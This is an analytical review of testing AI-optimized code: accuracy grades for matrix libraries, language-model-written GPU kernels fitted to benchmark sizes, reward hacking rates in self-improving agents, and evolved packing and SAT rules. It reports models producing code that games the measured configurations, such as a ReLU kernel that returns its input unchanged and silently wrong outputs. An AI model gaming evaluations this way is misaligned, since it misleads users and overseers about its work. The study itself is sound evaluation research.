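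The defence depends on how long a program would take to recognise a test matrix. Demmel and colleagues argue that a quick check, taking about n² operations, would also flag most other difficult matrices, so the program would slow down and give accurate answers on those too. A more selective check would take so long that the program would lose its speed advantage. They present this as an intuition, without proof. They also assume that developers want the highest speed at a given accuracy. A program that chose its method at random, or very rarely returned a wrong answer on purpose, could escape the tests.

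A failed test proves that the program violates the bound, but a passed test is evidence only for the sizes, ranges and hardware tested. Demmel and colleagues gave an A to five production libraries: Netlib BLAS, BLIS, OpenBLAS, Intel's oneMKL and Nvidia's cuBLAS. They used square matrices with 32 to 1,024 rows, so a library that switched to Strassen's method at 2,048 rows would have earned the same A. Libraries do change methods with size. In *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores*, Schwarz, Bayraktar and colleagues (2025) saw the error pattern of Nvidia's ordinary 64-bit routine change at 4,096 rows, which they interpret as a switch of algorithm. One of Demmel's co-authors works for Nvidia, but others can repeat the grading with the public code.

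The grades don't cover NaNs or infinities either. Demmel and colleagues propose a separate pass-or-fail check for these but have not yet written it. For now, a library that earns an A could still hide a NaN, as many of the GPU kernels in the earlier audit did.

### Emulated arithmetic that earns an A

Nvidia's cuBLAS earned its A with emulation switched on, while the research versions of the same idea earned a B. The research versions use a fixed number of slices. The method that Schwarz and colleagues developed for cuBLAS estimates how many bits each multiplication needs. For one row of A and one column of B, the estimate is:

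extra bits = largest exponent in the row + largest exponent in the column − largest exponent among their products

The largest exponents in the row (2^10, 1, 2^-10) and the column (2^-10, 1, 2^10) are both 10, but every product is 1, which has an exponent of 0, so the scheme needs 10 + 10 - 0 = 20 extra bits. *Short Update* (Vanover, 2026) gives a formula that adds these to the 53 bits of a 64-bit number's own digits and one bit for a carry. The total is 74 bits, which takes ten 8-bit slices, compared with seven without the extra bits. The work grows with the square of the number of slices, so ten slices take about twice as much as seven.

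Covering the whole range of 64-bit numbers would take about 2,100 bits. When the estimate is too high for emulation to be worthwhile, cuBLAS switches to ordinary 64-bit arithmetic. It does the same if the input contains a NaN or an infinity.

In experiments by Schwarz and colleagues, the version with the switch kept errors at the usual 64-bit level on the wide-range test, and the version without it failed. On random matrices with entries between 0 and 1, emulation met the A criterion without switching. A user can still turn the protection off. Bayraktar (2025), in *Precision Redefined*, warned that cuBLAS would fail the test for emulation if a user forced it to use a fixed number of bits.

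Emulation with 55 bits was up to 2.3 times as fast as ordinary 64-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's GB200 and up to 13.2 times as fast on the RTX Pro 6000, a card with little 64-bit hardware. The checks took less than 10% of the running time. However, cuBLAS passes the widest-range tests by using ordinary arithmetic, so it gains no speed on those matrices. The A grade and the 13-fold speedup therefore come from different inputs. In a more practical trial, a QR routine with the automatic choice of bits was up to 3.7 times as fast as with 64-bit arithmetic and just as accurate. With a fixed 55 bits it was slightly faster, but its errors grew with the size of the matrix.

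*Providing Accuracy Guarantees for the Fixed-Point Emulation of Matrix Multiplication* (Brower, Caday and Gunnels, 2026) measured where the switch happens, using matrices with entries between 2^-s and 2^s, for s up to 40. Emulation with a fixed 53 bits first lost its A when s was between 6 and 10, depending on the size of the matrix. With 101 bits, it first lost its A when s was between 32 and 35. Three rules that choose the number of bits for each multiplication kept the A for every s tested. They used emulation until s was between 24 and 30, then ordinary arithmetic. Where they used emulation, it was more accurate than ordinary arithmetic. For matrices with 1,024 rows, its score was at most 2.7, while ordinary arithmetic reached 53, against a limit of 1,024.

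Brower and colleagues also added one of these rules to GEMMul8, the research program that received one of the B grades. With the rule, it used emulation up to s = 10, with a score below 2, and ordinary arithmetic for larger s. The program therefore got a B because Demmel and colleagues ran it at a fixed precision, and emulation can do better. *Emulating DGEMM and ZGEMM with INT8 Matrix Engines on Intel Arc GPUs* (2026) reports a similar result on other hardware. In one difficult case, a version with 16 remainders per number had 10,000 times the error of ordinary arithmetic, and using 20 remainders removed the difference.

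Brower and colleagues also prove that the number of bits their rules choose keeps the error within the A limit on every input, provided that the program does the integer arithmetic exactly. Testing hidden code can't provide such a proof. The proof covers the rules but not the code that implements them. The researchers also constructed inputs to make the error as large as possible, and the worst reached 99.9% of the limit. Random inputs stayed below 40%, so random testing alone would have suggested a safety margin that does not exist.

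## Kernels fitted to the sizes on which they were measured

A kernel's speed, like a matrix library's accuracy, can depend on input size, so a search that measures speed at only a few sizes will favour code that is fast at those sizes. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) tested 53 kernels that language models had made faster, running each on one configuration that the search had never used. A configuration is an input size together with any other settings, such as the prime number in a cryptographic calculation. On these configurations, 16 of the 53 (30%) lost their speed advantage.

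### One hidden configuration per task

The kernels are written in Metal, Apple's counterpart to CUDA. The 22 tasks come from two benchmarks. Metal-Sci has 10 tasks from scientific computing, such as simulating waves, fluids and particles. Metal-ZK has 12 from cryptography, mostly parts of zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The output of the scientific kernels must match a reference within a tolerance, while the cryptographic kernels work with integers and their output must match exactly.

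Each search starts from a working kernel. In each round, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 receives the best kernel so far, the latest attempt and the results of both, and writes a new version. If the new version scores higher, it replaces the best kernel. Most searches ran for 10 to 15 rounds, and 65 searches finished.

The score covers three configurations. For each one, the evaluator divides the kernel's speed by the highest speed the hardware allows, which gives the fractions f₁, f₂ and f₃. If all three outputs are correct, the score is:

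score = (f₁ × f₂ × f₃)^(1/3)

If any output is wrong, the score is zero. After each round, the model receives the speed and correctness results for every configuration except the fourth, which is held out. After the search ends, the evaluator runs the original kernel and the winning kernel on the held-out configuration.

Gallego counts a search as a win if the final kernel is at least 1.05 times as fast as the original on the three search configurations. The win carries over if the kernel is also correct and at least 1.05 times as fast on the held-out configuration. Of the 53 wins, 37 carried over, some with their full speedup. For example, Opus made a kernel for elliptic-curve arithmetic 2.70 times as fast on the search configurations, and it was 2.71 times as fast on the held-out one, which used a different curve.

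With 53 wins, the true failure rate could be from about 20% to 44%, even if the searches were independent. Gallego repeated three of Opus's searches to see how much chance affected the results. One gave nearly the same speedups as before. Another again produced a kernel about 11% slower than the original on the held-out configuration, but for a different reason. The third found no improvement.

### A Fourier transform kernel for three sizes

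The clearest example comes from an earlier paper, Gallego (2026), in *Metal-Sci*. A Fourier transform turns N samples of a signal into N frequency components. Component k is:

Yₖ = Σₙ Xₙ e^(−2πikn/N)

Calculating this sum directly takes N multiplications for each component. The fast Fourier transform (FFT) shares partial sums between components and needs only log₂ N stages, with about one multiplication per component in each stage. A three-dimensional transform applies the same calculation to every line of a cube, along each axis in turn.

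The search used cubes with sides of 32, 64 and 128. GPT-5.5 wrote a separate fast routine for each of these lengths and reached a 2.95x speedup, compared with 1.19x for Gemini and 1.03x for Opus. For any other length, GPT-5.5's kernel calculates the sum directly.

The held-out cube had a side of 256. At that length, the FFT needs 8 stages, while the direct sum needs 256 multiplications per component, about 32 times as much arithmetic. GPT-5.5's kernel took more than four times as long as the original, a speedup of 0.23. The slowdown was less than 32-fold probably because the original kernel spends much of its time moving data. Gemini's kernel kept its full speedup of 1.20 on the same cube.

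GPT-5.5's kernel still returned the right answer, so it would have passed a held-out test that checked only correctness. The evaluator has to measure speed on the new size too. Calling the original code for every length without a fast routine would fix the kernel, keeping the gain on the three known sizes and adding almost no time on the others.

### How the winners failed

Gallego uses the term fingerprinting for code whose behaviour depends on recognizing the benchmark's configurations. It accounts for most of the failures, but not all of them:

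| Type | Cases | Example | Search speedup | Held-out speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast for the measured case, neglected elsewhere | 9 | Polynomial sums, Opus | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Wrong code that the search never ran | 2 | Table lookups, Gemini | 36.5 | Wrong output |
| Method suited to the test data's statistics | 3 | Sorting points into buckets, Gemini | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| Branch for a disclosed held-out configuration | 4, counted as carrying over | Kyber transform, GPT-5.5 | 3.92 | 4.08 |
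| No room for improvement | 2 | Wave simulation, Opus | 1.26 | 1.00 |

The first four rows are Gallego's four types of failure, and the last is harmless.

In the polynomial task, every search configuration had degree 2. Opus wrote a tuned branch for degree 2 and left a slow general routine for all other degrees, including the held-out degree of 3. Anyone reading the code can find such a branch, but Opus also wrote a multiplication kernel with no new branch whose speedup fell from 2.10 in the search configurations to 0.34 in the held-out one. This kernel gave each thread a small table for a shared multiplication routine. The compiler inserted that routine 3 times per thread in the search configurations and 15 times in the held-out one, where the tables no longer fitted in the fast registers.

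Gemini's lookup kernel had a wrong constant in the arithmetic for a second prime number. The constant was off by 5 in about 9.2 billion, and no search configuration used that prime. GPT-5.5 wrote the same part correctly, and its kernel was still 27 times as fast as the original on the held-out configuration.

For the bucket task, the held-out data had a different distribution. During the search, the points were spread evenly over the buckets, and Gemini assigned each bucket to a single thread. In the held-out data, one bucket received about 38% of the points, so one thread had to process all the points in that bucket while the others waited.

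The fourth type arose because three of the twelve Metal-ZK task descriptions mistakenly revealed the held-out configuration. The description for Kyber, an encryption standard, said that the modulus could be 3329 or 8380417. The search used only 3329, but GPT-5.5 wrote a fast routine for each. Its kernel passed the held-out test, but because the description had revealed the second modulus, the test measured how well the model had read the description.

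Gallego repeated the searches for these three tasks with and without the disclosure. All four branches that models had written for a disclosed configuration disappeared when the description left it out. On the Kyber task, GPT-5.5's held-out speedup also fell from 2.31 to 0.68. Gallego attributes this drop to removing the disclosure, which is doubtful because the other two models' results changed just as much in the opposite direction. Opus went from a wrong output to a speedup of 2.29, and Gemini from 0.54 to 2.17, although neither had written a branch for the disclosed modulus. With one run per condition, GPT-5.5's drop could be chance.

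The classification is uncertain in places. A language model assigned the types, and a second model that was not shown the first one's answers assigned the same type in 15 of 21 cases. Most disagreements were over borderline cases, such as whether a small slowdown was overfitting or timing noise.

### When specialization is legitimate

A separate routine for one size can be as legitimate as the special routines for structured matrices in numerical libraries. If the size is fixed when the kernel is compiled, the compiler can unroll loops and reserve exactly the right amount of memory. *KernelBench-Verified* accepts this optimization, so its hidden tests change the input values but not the shapes. Those tests exposed a ReLU kernel by GPT-5.5 that checked for the expected shape and then returned its input unchanged. The standard test used only positive numbers, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and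 reported a 374-fold speedup. The shape check alone would have been acceptable, but the kernel gave wrong results for inputs of that shape that contained negative numbers.

A Metal-Sci task that draws random samples from a probability distribution shows the difference between safe and unsafe specialization. The search used distributions with 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, and the held-out one had 24:

| Model | Treatment of 24 dimensions | Search speedup | Held-out speedup |
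|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Uses the routine for 32 | 10.6 | Wrong output |
| Gemini | Uses a general routine | 10.7 | 17.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Has a routine for 24, and a general one for other sizes | 7.19 | 18.6 |

Opus's kernel processed 32 entries where the data had only 24, and the spread of its samples was far from the correct value. It gave no error message to warn the user. Some of the QR contest entries reportedly crashed on other sizes, which a user would at least have noticed.

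Specialization is therefore safe if the kernel handles every other permitted size correctly and about as fast as the code it replaces, or rejects it with a clear error. Gallego's test is stricter. GPT-5.5's fluid simulation kernel had a special branch for one of the measured grids and ran at 1.33 times the original speed in the search, but at 1.01 times on the held-out grid. Gallego counts this as a failure because the gain did not carry over, although a user who installed the kernel would lose nothing.

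### Does this require an intention to cheat?

Nobody asked the models to exploit the benchmark, and the search followed a simple rule. Gallego concludes that selection pressure alone produces fingerprinting, "without requiring intent". The multiplication kernel supports this, because Opus's reasoning over ten rounds never mentioned the mode where the kernel turned out to be slow.

The fitting looks more deliberate in other kernels. Opus wrote a branch for degree 2 and described that degree as "the benchmark case". GPT-5.5 justified the special branch in its fluid or magnetism kernel by writing "since the benchmark sizes are already known". These remarks show that the models knew they were writing for the benchmark, but not that they considered it cheating. The prompt defined the score as an average over the benchmark's sizes, so making those sizes fast is a reasonable response.

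The study also didn't test models writing kernels without selection, so it can't show that selection is the cause. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) provides indirect evidence. In its experiment, models wrote CUDA kernels for ten stated input sizes, without a search. They mostly reused the same few settings whatever the size, and for matrix multiplication three values covered up to 78% of the kernels. Naming a size was therefore not enough to make the models fit their code to it, which is consistent with Gallego's explanation, but the tasks and hardware were different.

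The model's motive makes little difference to testing. A run on the held-out configuration catches the multiplication kernel, but a monitor that looks for plans to cheat in the model's reasoning would miss it.

### Self-improving agents and a held-out use

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, reports much higher failure rates. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reprints the full study, which tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5. Each agent edited a program for 100 steps, building on its best-scoring versions.

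The study used 43 tasks from KernelBench and 10 from ALE-Bench, a collection of difficult contest problems in areas such as scheduling and packing. For the KernelBench tasks, the agent received the speed of its kernel when run alone, and the held-out measure was the training speed of a complete model containing that kernel. For the ALE-Bench tasks, the agent received its score on a few test cases, and the held-out measure was the score on the full set.

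An optimization counted as reward hacking if it improved the visible measure but not the held-out one. This happened in 73.8% of the KernelBench optimizations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench ones. These averages include runs with a proposed remedy, and in the runs without it the rates were 78.5% and 44.1%.

The remedy was self-critique. At some steps, the agent reviewed its own history and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it found signs of this, the warning went into later prompts. The study tried three probabilities of a review after each step, and also a version that held a review whenever the visible score improved:

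| When the agent reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each improvement | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15% of steps appeared to help on KernelBench, but reviewing 10% or 20% did not. There is no obvious reason for self-critique to work only at the middle setting, so something else may have differed between the runs. Reviewing every improvement lowered the rate by 19 points on KernelBench and raised it by 21 on ALE-Bench. A developer could not rely on either version of self-critique for a new task.

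A change to the whole search procedure gave a more promising result. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a system rewrite the code of a research agent and keep the versions that did best on a set of tasks. They then tested three versions on 38 combinations of a kernel and a model to train, which had played no part in the selection. The reward hacking rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 39% for an intermediate version and 32% for the last. An agent designed by people had a rate of 39%, so the last version did better than it by about three of the 38 cases.

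### How the rate depends on the definition

Gallego's 30% and the workshop study's 73.8% measure different things. Gallego runs a kernel alone on a new configuration, while the workshop study puts it into a larger program. A kernel that disables the gradient calculation needed for training would rightly fail the workshop study's test. But a correct and faster kernel can also fail that test if it accounts for too little of the training time.

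In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) measured where complete models spend their running time. In transformers, the design behind language models, 80% to 86% of that time went to matrix multiplication in Nvidia's library and to FlashAttention, both already highly optimized. The researchers estimate that new kernels could realistically speed up the whole model by only about 1%.

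If a kernel accounts for 2% of training time and becomes 1.2 times as fast, training speeds up by about 0.3%. When the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1%, more than a third of tests will show no gain and classify a real improvement as reward hacking. The average difference between visible and held-out gains was large, between 70% and 96% of the baseline for the three models, but dilution could explain much of that too. The published rates don't separate broken kernels from sound ones whose effect was too small to measure.

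The reported rise over time is also ambiguous. The abstract gives a reward hacking rate of 26.4% after 10 steps and 57.8% after 100. The main text describes the same figures as the share of tasks with a visible gain minus the share with a held-out gain. That difference equals the hacking rate only if every task with a held-out gain also has a visible gain.

Neither version shows that later improvements are less trustworthy than early ones. Suppose 73.8% of visible gains fail the held-out test at every stage. If 36% of tasks have a visible gain after 10 steps and 78% after 100, the share of all tasks with a failed gain rises from about 26% to 58% because more tasks have a gain to test. To show that longer searches produce worse gains, the study would have to report the failure rate among visible gains at each step.

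The threshold matters in Gallego's study too. The same 53 wins give very different rates:

| What counts as a failure on the held-out configuration | Wins | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | 2 | 4% |
| Wrong, or more than 10% slower than the original | 6 | 11% |
| Wrong, or slower by any amount | 12 | 23% |
| Wrong, or less than 1.05 times as fast (Gallego's definition) | 16 | 30% |
| The same, plus branches for a disclosed configuration | 20 | 38% |

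Even Gallego's definition is lenient towards large gains that shrink. It counts the speedup of Opus's table lookup kernel as carrying over, although it fell from 44x to 4.8x. If a report gives both speedups for every kernel, readers can apply the threshold that suits their use.

Zhao and colleagues later used a different definition for SpecBench, a benchmark of 30 larger programming tasks. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine features without adding requirements to the written specification. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates. This removes dilution, but it can't distinguish gaming from ordinary bugs. Weaker models had larger differences, which would also happen if they were worse at making features work together.

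### Building a held-out set

Testing a kernel on a single held-out configuration can expose a bad one, as in the Fourier transform example, but a pass is weak evidence that the kernel works on other sizes. If a kernel fails on 10% of the sizes a user needs, one randomly chosen size has a 10% chance of revealing the problem. The chance of at least one failure in n random sizes is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which reaches 95% at n = 29. Running a finished kernel on 29 sizes usually takes seconds or minutes, far less time than the search that produced it.

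Estimating the average performance takes more configurations, especially if the search has already used the results. Gallego derives a limit on how far a measured average can exceed the true one. For N randomly drawn configurations and k bits of feedback, the excess is at most:

range of possible scores × √(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N))

Here β is the accepted chance that the limit fails. Ten rounds that each return only "better" or "worse" give 10 bits, and keeping the excess below a tenth of the range with 95% confidence then takes about 530 configurations. Gallego's searches returned exact speeds, which for three configurations can carry 1,920 bits over ten rounds. The same guarantee would then take about 67,000 configurations, so with only three, the searches' scores had no guarantee. These numbers describe the worst case, and most searches will produce a smaller excess, but the formula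 shows why more detailed score reports make a test set become unreliable sooner.

The formula also applies to a held-out set that developers consult repeatedly. Each yes-or-no answer that influences what they do next adds one bit, and keeping the same accuracy requires about 35 more configurations per bit. After 100 such answers, the set would need about 3,650 configurations. Drawing new configurations is usually easier, since a kernel can have almost unlimited input sizes. Developers can use one set to decide whether to restart or change the search, and draw another for a single final test.

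The new sizes should be hard for a model to guess. Powers of two are easy to guess, and Gallego's held-out grids, with sides of 192 and 1,536, exposed special branches partly because those sizes are not powers of two. Standard values are also poor choices, even if the task description omits them. In one hashing task, GPT-5.5 included the held-out length of 32 bytes without being told about it, because that length is in a published standard. If the evaluator instead picks a size at random from 100,000 possibilities, a kernel with special branches for ten sizes has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of covering it.

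Testing at a random size doesn't prevent every kind of fitting. A branch for all sizes below 1,000 covers many values, and a method suited to evenly spread data works at any size until the data change. A held-out set therefore needs unusual sizes within the search's range, sizes beyond it, and different data. The sizes of related inputs must also be compatible. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) describes a tester that generates these dimensions jointly, so that two matrices can still be multiplied after their sizes change.

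A held-out configuration can also make a sound kernel look like a failure. Opus's wave simulation was no faster than the original on its held-out grid because the original kernel already ran at about 97% of the hardware's limit there. Reporting how close the original kernel comes to that limit makes such cases easy to recognize. The original and new kernels should also run in the same session, since Gallego found that one kernel's measured speed could shift by tens of percentage points between sessions, depending on the chip's temperature and what was in its cache.

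Srikanth and colleagues' system chose among 100 versions of the research agent by their scores on data that the agent could not access, so those scores were part of the search. The final test used four other benchmarks that had never influenced the search. On these, the last version matched or beat the agent designed by people.

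## Packing, scheduling and SAT-solving rules on unfamiliar problems

A rule for packing items into bins is an improvement if it uses fewer bins, and the number it uses depends on the items. Unlike a kernel, the rule can't return a wrong answer on an unfamiliar input, because every packing is valid as long as no bin overflows.

The best-known example comes from FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023. One of its tasks was online bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and a program has to put each one into a bin before the next arrives. All bins have the same capacity, and the aim is to use as few as possible. The usual baselines are two simple rules. First fit puts an item in the first bin with enough room, and best fit puts it in the fullest bin with enough room.

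FunSearch evolved only a short function inside a fixed packing program. For each new item, the function scores every bin, and the program puts the item in the bin with the highest score. One such function came from a search on 20 lists of 120 items, with sizes drawn evenly from 20 to 100 and bins of capacity 150. Another came from a search on five lists of 5,000 items, with bins of capacity 100. Their sizes followed a Weibull distribution, a lopsided bell curve that here puts about four fifths of the sizes between 20 and 60.

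On new lists from the same distributions, both rules beat the baselines. Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, measured the average excess, which is the percentage by which the number of bins exceeds the total size of the items divided by the capacity:

| Item sizes | Items | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, 20 to 100 | 120 | 6.42 | 5.81 | 5.30 |
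| Even, 20 to 100 | 250 | 6.45 | 6.06 | 4.19 |
| Even, 20 to 100 | 500 | 5.74 | 5.37 | 3.11 |
| Even, 20 to 100 | 1,000 | 5.23 | 4.94 | 2.47 |
| Weibull | 1,000 | 5.14 | 4.63 | 3.66 |
| Weibull | 5,000 | 4.46 | 4.14 | 0.69 |
| Weibull | 10,000 | 4.31 | 4.00 | 0.37 |

These gains are real, and they grow with the length of the list. The rule for evenly spread sizes does best on lists eight times as long as those used in its search.

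### How the rule works and where it loses

The code of that rule is a chain of if-statements about the space that would remain in a bin after the item goes in. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out what it does in practice:

1. If some bin would have 7 units or less left, it uses the tightest such bin, with a few ties.
2. Otherwise, it uses the first bin that would have more than 21 units left, opening a new one if necessary.

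FunSearch's rule never leaves between 8 and 21 units free in a bin. This suits the items used in the search, the smallest of which has size 20. If a bin has 15 units left, for example, no item can fill them and they are wasted. Best fit leaves many bins with gaps like this, while FunSearch's rule keeps the bins open until a better match arrives. On a short list that match may never arrive, and Herrmann and Pallez found that best fit is better on average for fewer than 90 items.

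Two short lists show how much depends on the sizes. The bins again have a capacity of 150:

| Items, in order of arrival | Best fit | FunSearch's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 75, 60, 75, 90 | 75+60, 75, 90 (3 bins) | 75+75, 60+90 (2 bins) |
| 44, 46, 45, 43, 47, 45 | 44+46+45, 43+47+45 (2 bins) | 44+46, 45+43, 47+45 (3 bins) |

In the first list, best fit puts the 60 on top of the 75 and wastes 15 units. FunSearch's rule opens a second bin and later fills both exactly. In the second list, a third item would leave between 13 and 17 units, so the rule keeps opening new bins, leaving space for better-fitting items that never arrive. The same happens with any list of sizes from 43 to 47, and on a long list the rule uses 50% more bins than best fit. All these sizes lie between 20 and 100, so a user who checked only the range would miss the problem.

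Reading the code would help with this rule but much less with the Weibull one. The Weibull rule's last step subtracts the neighbouring bin's score from each bin's score. Herrmann and Pallez had to run the rule and compare its choices with those of simpler rules. They found that it usually avoids leaving a gap of less than about 20, unless the item fits exactly, but this threshold doesn't appear in the code.

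### Twelve other sets of packing problems

Sim and colleagues compared five evolved rules with five hand-designed ones on 6,064 packing problems from 12 published sets. Three of the evolved rules came from FunSearch and two from a later system called Evolution of Heuristics. Bin capacities ranged from 50 to 1.5 million, and the lists had from 27 to a million items.

Best fit ranked first overall and had the lowest average excess on 10 of the 12 sets. FunSearch's rule for evenly spread sizes ranked second, though it was never outright best on a set. Another FunSearch rule did best on one set but ranked eighth overall, and one of the later system's rules did best on the only set with Weibull sizes. FunSearch's Weibull rule ranked last on every set, including the Weibull set, whose distribution has different parameters. On average, it used 113% more bins than the minimum, compared with 5.9%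 more for best fit.

The ranking adds up the averages of the 12 sets, so a set of 10 problems counts as much as one of 3,840. It also favors the second-placed rule. That rule's thresholds of 7 and 21 are fixed, and few placements in a bin of capacity 10,000 leave so little space. In those bins the rule behaves almost like first fit, a sound general rule that FunSearch did not discover.

Sim and colleagues also retuned the numbers in the evolved rules with a standard optimizer, using five lists per rule from the original distributions. This barely changed the results on the 12 sets, and they concluded that the rules were too specialized for tuning to help. The evidence for that is weak. The retuned version of the second-placed rule did worse than the original even on its own distribution, probably because five lists were too few to tune it.

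Later search systems still test on FunSearch's distribution. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) scores its packing rules on 100 hidden lists of 120 items with sizes from 20 to 100. A good score on these lists doesn't show how well a rule would work for a user whose items are all about size 45.

### A scheduling rule in production

AlphaEvolve's rule for Google's data centres solves a similar problem with two kinds of capacity. Each incoming job needs processor time and memory, and Google's scheduler, Borg, chooses a machine for it. A machine that runs out of memory can take no more jobs, so any processors it still has free go unused.

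The new rule, which Google DeepMind published in its white paper, fits in one line. Let c be the job's processor requirement divided by the machine's free processors, and m the same ratio for memory. The score is:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more than 2 otherwise. The rule therefore favours machines on which the job would use the same fraction of each free resource. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes. On a machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, both ratios are 0.5 and the score is −3. On one with 2.5 processors and 40 gigabytes free, the ratios are 0.8 and 0.2 and the score is −5.25. Placing the job on the second machine would leave 32 gigabytes free but only half a processor.

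Borg applies the rule only to machines it has already found can run the job, so a bad rule could waste capacity but could not put a job where it doesn't fit. The rule must still work well on workloads that the search did not use. AlphaEvolve started from the existing production rule and scored candidates in a simulator on past snapshots of Google's workloads. Google DeepMind then tested the best candidate on more recent workloads, where it still beat the old rule, and deployed it across all of Google's data centres. Later measurements matched the simulator's results. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, which would otherwise be stranded.

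By May 2025 the rule had been in production for over a year. This is a harder test than FunSearch's packing rules faced, because the workloads came from real users rather than from the distribution used in the search. But all the evidence comes from Google. The white paper gives no margin of error for the 0.7% and does not explain how Google estimated the old rule's performance on the same days. Google Cloud repeated the figure in December 2025, but that was not a second measurement. The white paper describes the rule as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity, so another company would have to test it again.

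### SAT solvers and proof certificates

A SAT solver determines whether any assignment of values to a formula's true-or-false variables makes the formula true. Engineers use these solvers to verify circuits and software. A solver can give a wrong answer, but anyone can check each answer without trusting the solver.

If the solver finds a suitable assignment, a checker substitutes the values and evaluates the formula. If the solver answers that no assignment exists, it has to supply a proof. Take four conditions that must all hold:

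- x or y
- x or not y
- not x or y
- not x or not y

The first line of a proof could be "x". To check it, the checker assumes that x is false. The first condition then forces y to be true and the second forces it to be false, which is a contradiction, so x must be true. The checker adds this to the list. With x true, the third and fourth conditions contradict each other in the same way, so no assignment satisfies all the conditions. The checker only follows forced values and never has to search, so it is simple enough for researchers to verify formally.

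The annual SAT Competition checks solvers' answers. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that a formula counts as unsolved if the checker runs out of time. The organizers disqualify a solver that returns a false assignment or declares a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same safeguard in SATLUTION, an Nvidia system in which Claude models rewrite entire solvers. SATLUTION started with five solvers from the 2024 competition and ran for 70 cycles. Each new version had to compile and solve 115 easy formulas, then solve harder ones with known answers while a checker tested every assignment and every proof. Only versions that passed were timed on the 400 formulas of the 2024 competition.

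During the search, 11 versions crashed on some formulas and 4 gave wrong results or invalid proofs. In an earlier trial of 20 cycles without written rules for the models, 7 versions failed and 8 became much slower. Some changes made the solver stop early and guess that a formula was satisfiable. An evaluator that compared only the one-word answer would have rewarded many of those guesses.

To measure the evolved solvers' speed on formulas that the search had not used, Yu and colleagues ran them on the 400 formulas of the 2025 competition. The best three solved 347, 345 and 344. On the same machines, the official winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 334, and the runner-up, Kissat-public, solved 331. Rerunning these two solvers was essential because their official counts were 327 and 321, and using those would have increased the best evolved solver's lead over the winner from 13 formulas to 20.

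Although the test used another year's problems, many types of formula in it had probably appeared before. Codel and colleagues list only 184 of the 400 formulas as new submissions. Another 116 were older formulas that earlier competitions had not used, and 100 came from an anniversary track. If Yu and colleagues also picked the best three by their 2025 scores, the selection effect accounts for part of the lead.

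The developers of the 2025 winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, had also used a language model to optimize an existing solver, according to Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*. The solver was therefore only partly "human-designed", as Yu and colleagues describe it. Its victory is better outside evidence that language models can improve solvers than SATLUTION's own test, because the organizers ran it themselves under the competition's rules. The gain was uneven, however, as AE-Kissat-MAB solved 10 more satisfiable formulas than the runner-up but 4 fewer unsatisfiable ones. SATLUTION does not appear in the official results, and Green and colleagues left it out of their comparison because its code is not public.

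They did compare the overall winners of the last four competitions on 189 families of formulas. The formulas in a family share an origin, such as a particular verification tool. Kissat's 2024 version was the best of the four on 32% of the families, AE-Kissat-MAB on 30.5%, the 2026 winner on 20.6% and the 2023 winner on 16.9%, so a newer winner is often the wrong choice for a particular user.

### Solvers for a single family

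Green and colleagues exploited this by having GPT-5.6 Sol write a separate solver for each family. The model received 80% of the family's formulas, and the evaluator kept the rest for testing. Each solver cost $37 on average. On the held-out formulas, the new solvers beat the best of the four champions in 121 of the 189 families. Across all families, their scores, which combine running time with a penalty for unsolved formulas, were 12 times better on average.

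Including the time to check the proofs reduces the advantage to 5 times. In one family, a 917-fold advantage became a loss because the new solver quickly produced proofs that took very long to check. Whether the new solver is an improvement therefore depends on whether the user trusts it or needs certified answers.

These specialized solvers handle unfamiliar problems better than FunSearch's packing rules do. Almost all of them (97%) check whether a formula has the expected structure, and most of them quickly return "unknown" on other families. In all the tests on other families, the researchers found only one wrong answer caused by a solver. That solver read long lines in blocks of 64 kilobytes and dropped any minus sign at the end of a block. Random testing would probably have missed this bug, but the checker rejected the answer. Six other rejections came from a bug in the proof-checking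 software.

The worst result shows that a single formula can reverse a comparison on a small held-out set. One family contained ten ordinary formulas and an eleventh with its variables renamed and its clauses reordered. The eleventh happened to land in the held-out set. The specialist scored 10,000 times worse than the champions with that formula included and 14 times better without it.

A general solver assembled from more than a hundred early specialized solvers won the 2026 SAT competition's ranking for satisfiable formulas. The organizers tested it independently, but the specialized solvers were developed on a database of formulas from more than twenty years of competitions, so the result is strongest evidence for formula families that recur.

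### Was the old method tuned as hard?

Best fit has no settings and no information about which item sizes to expect. FunSearch's rule came from a long search on one known distribution, so comparing the two rules mixes the value of the search with the value of knowing the distribution. Herrmann and Pallez separated these effects using a simple rule with two thresholds, a and b. It puts an item in the tightest bin if at most a units would remain there, and otherwise only in a bin that would have at least b units left.

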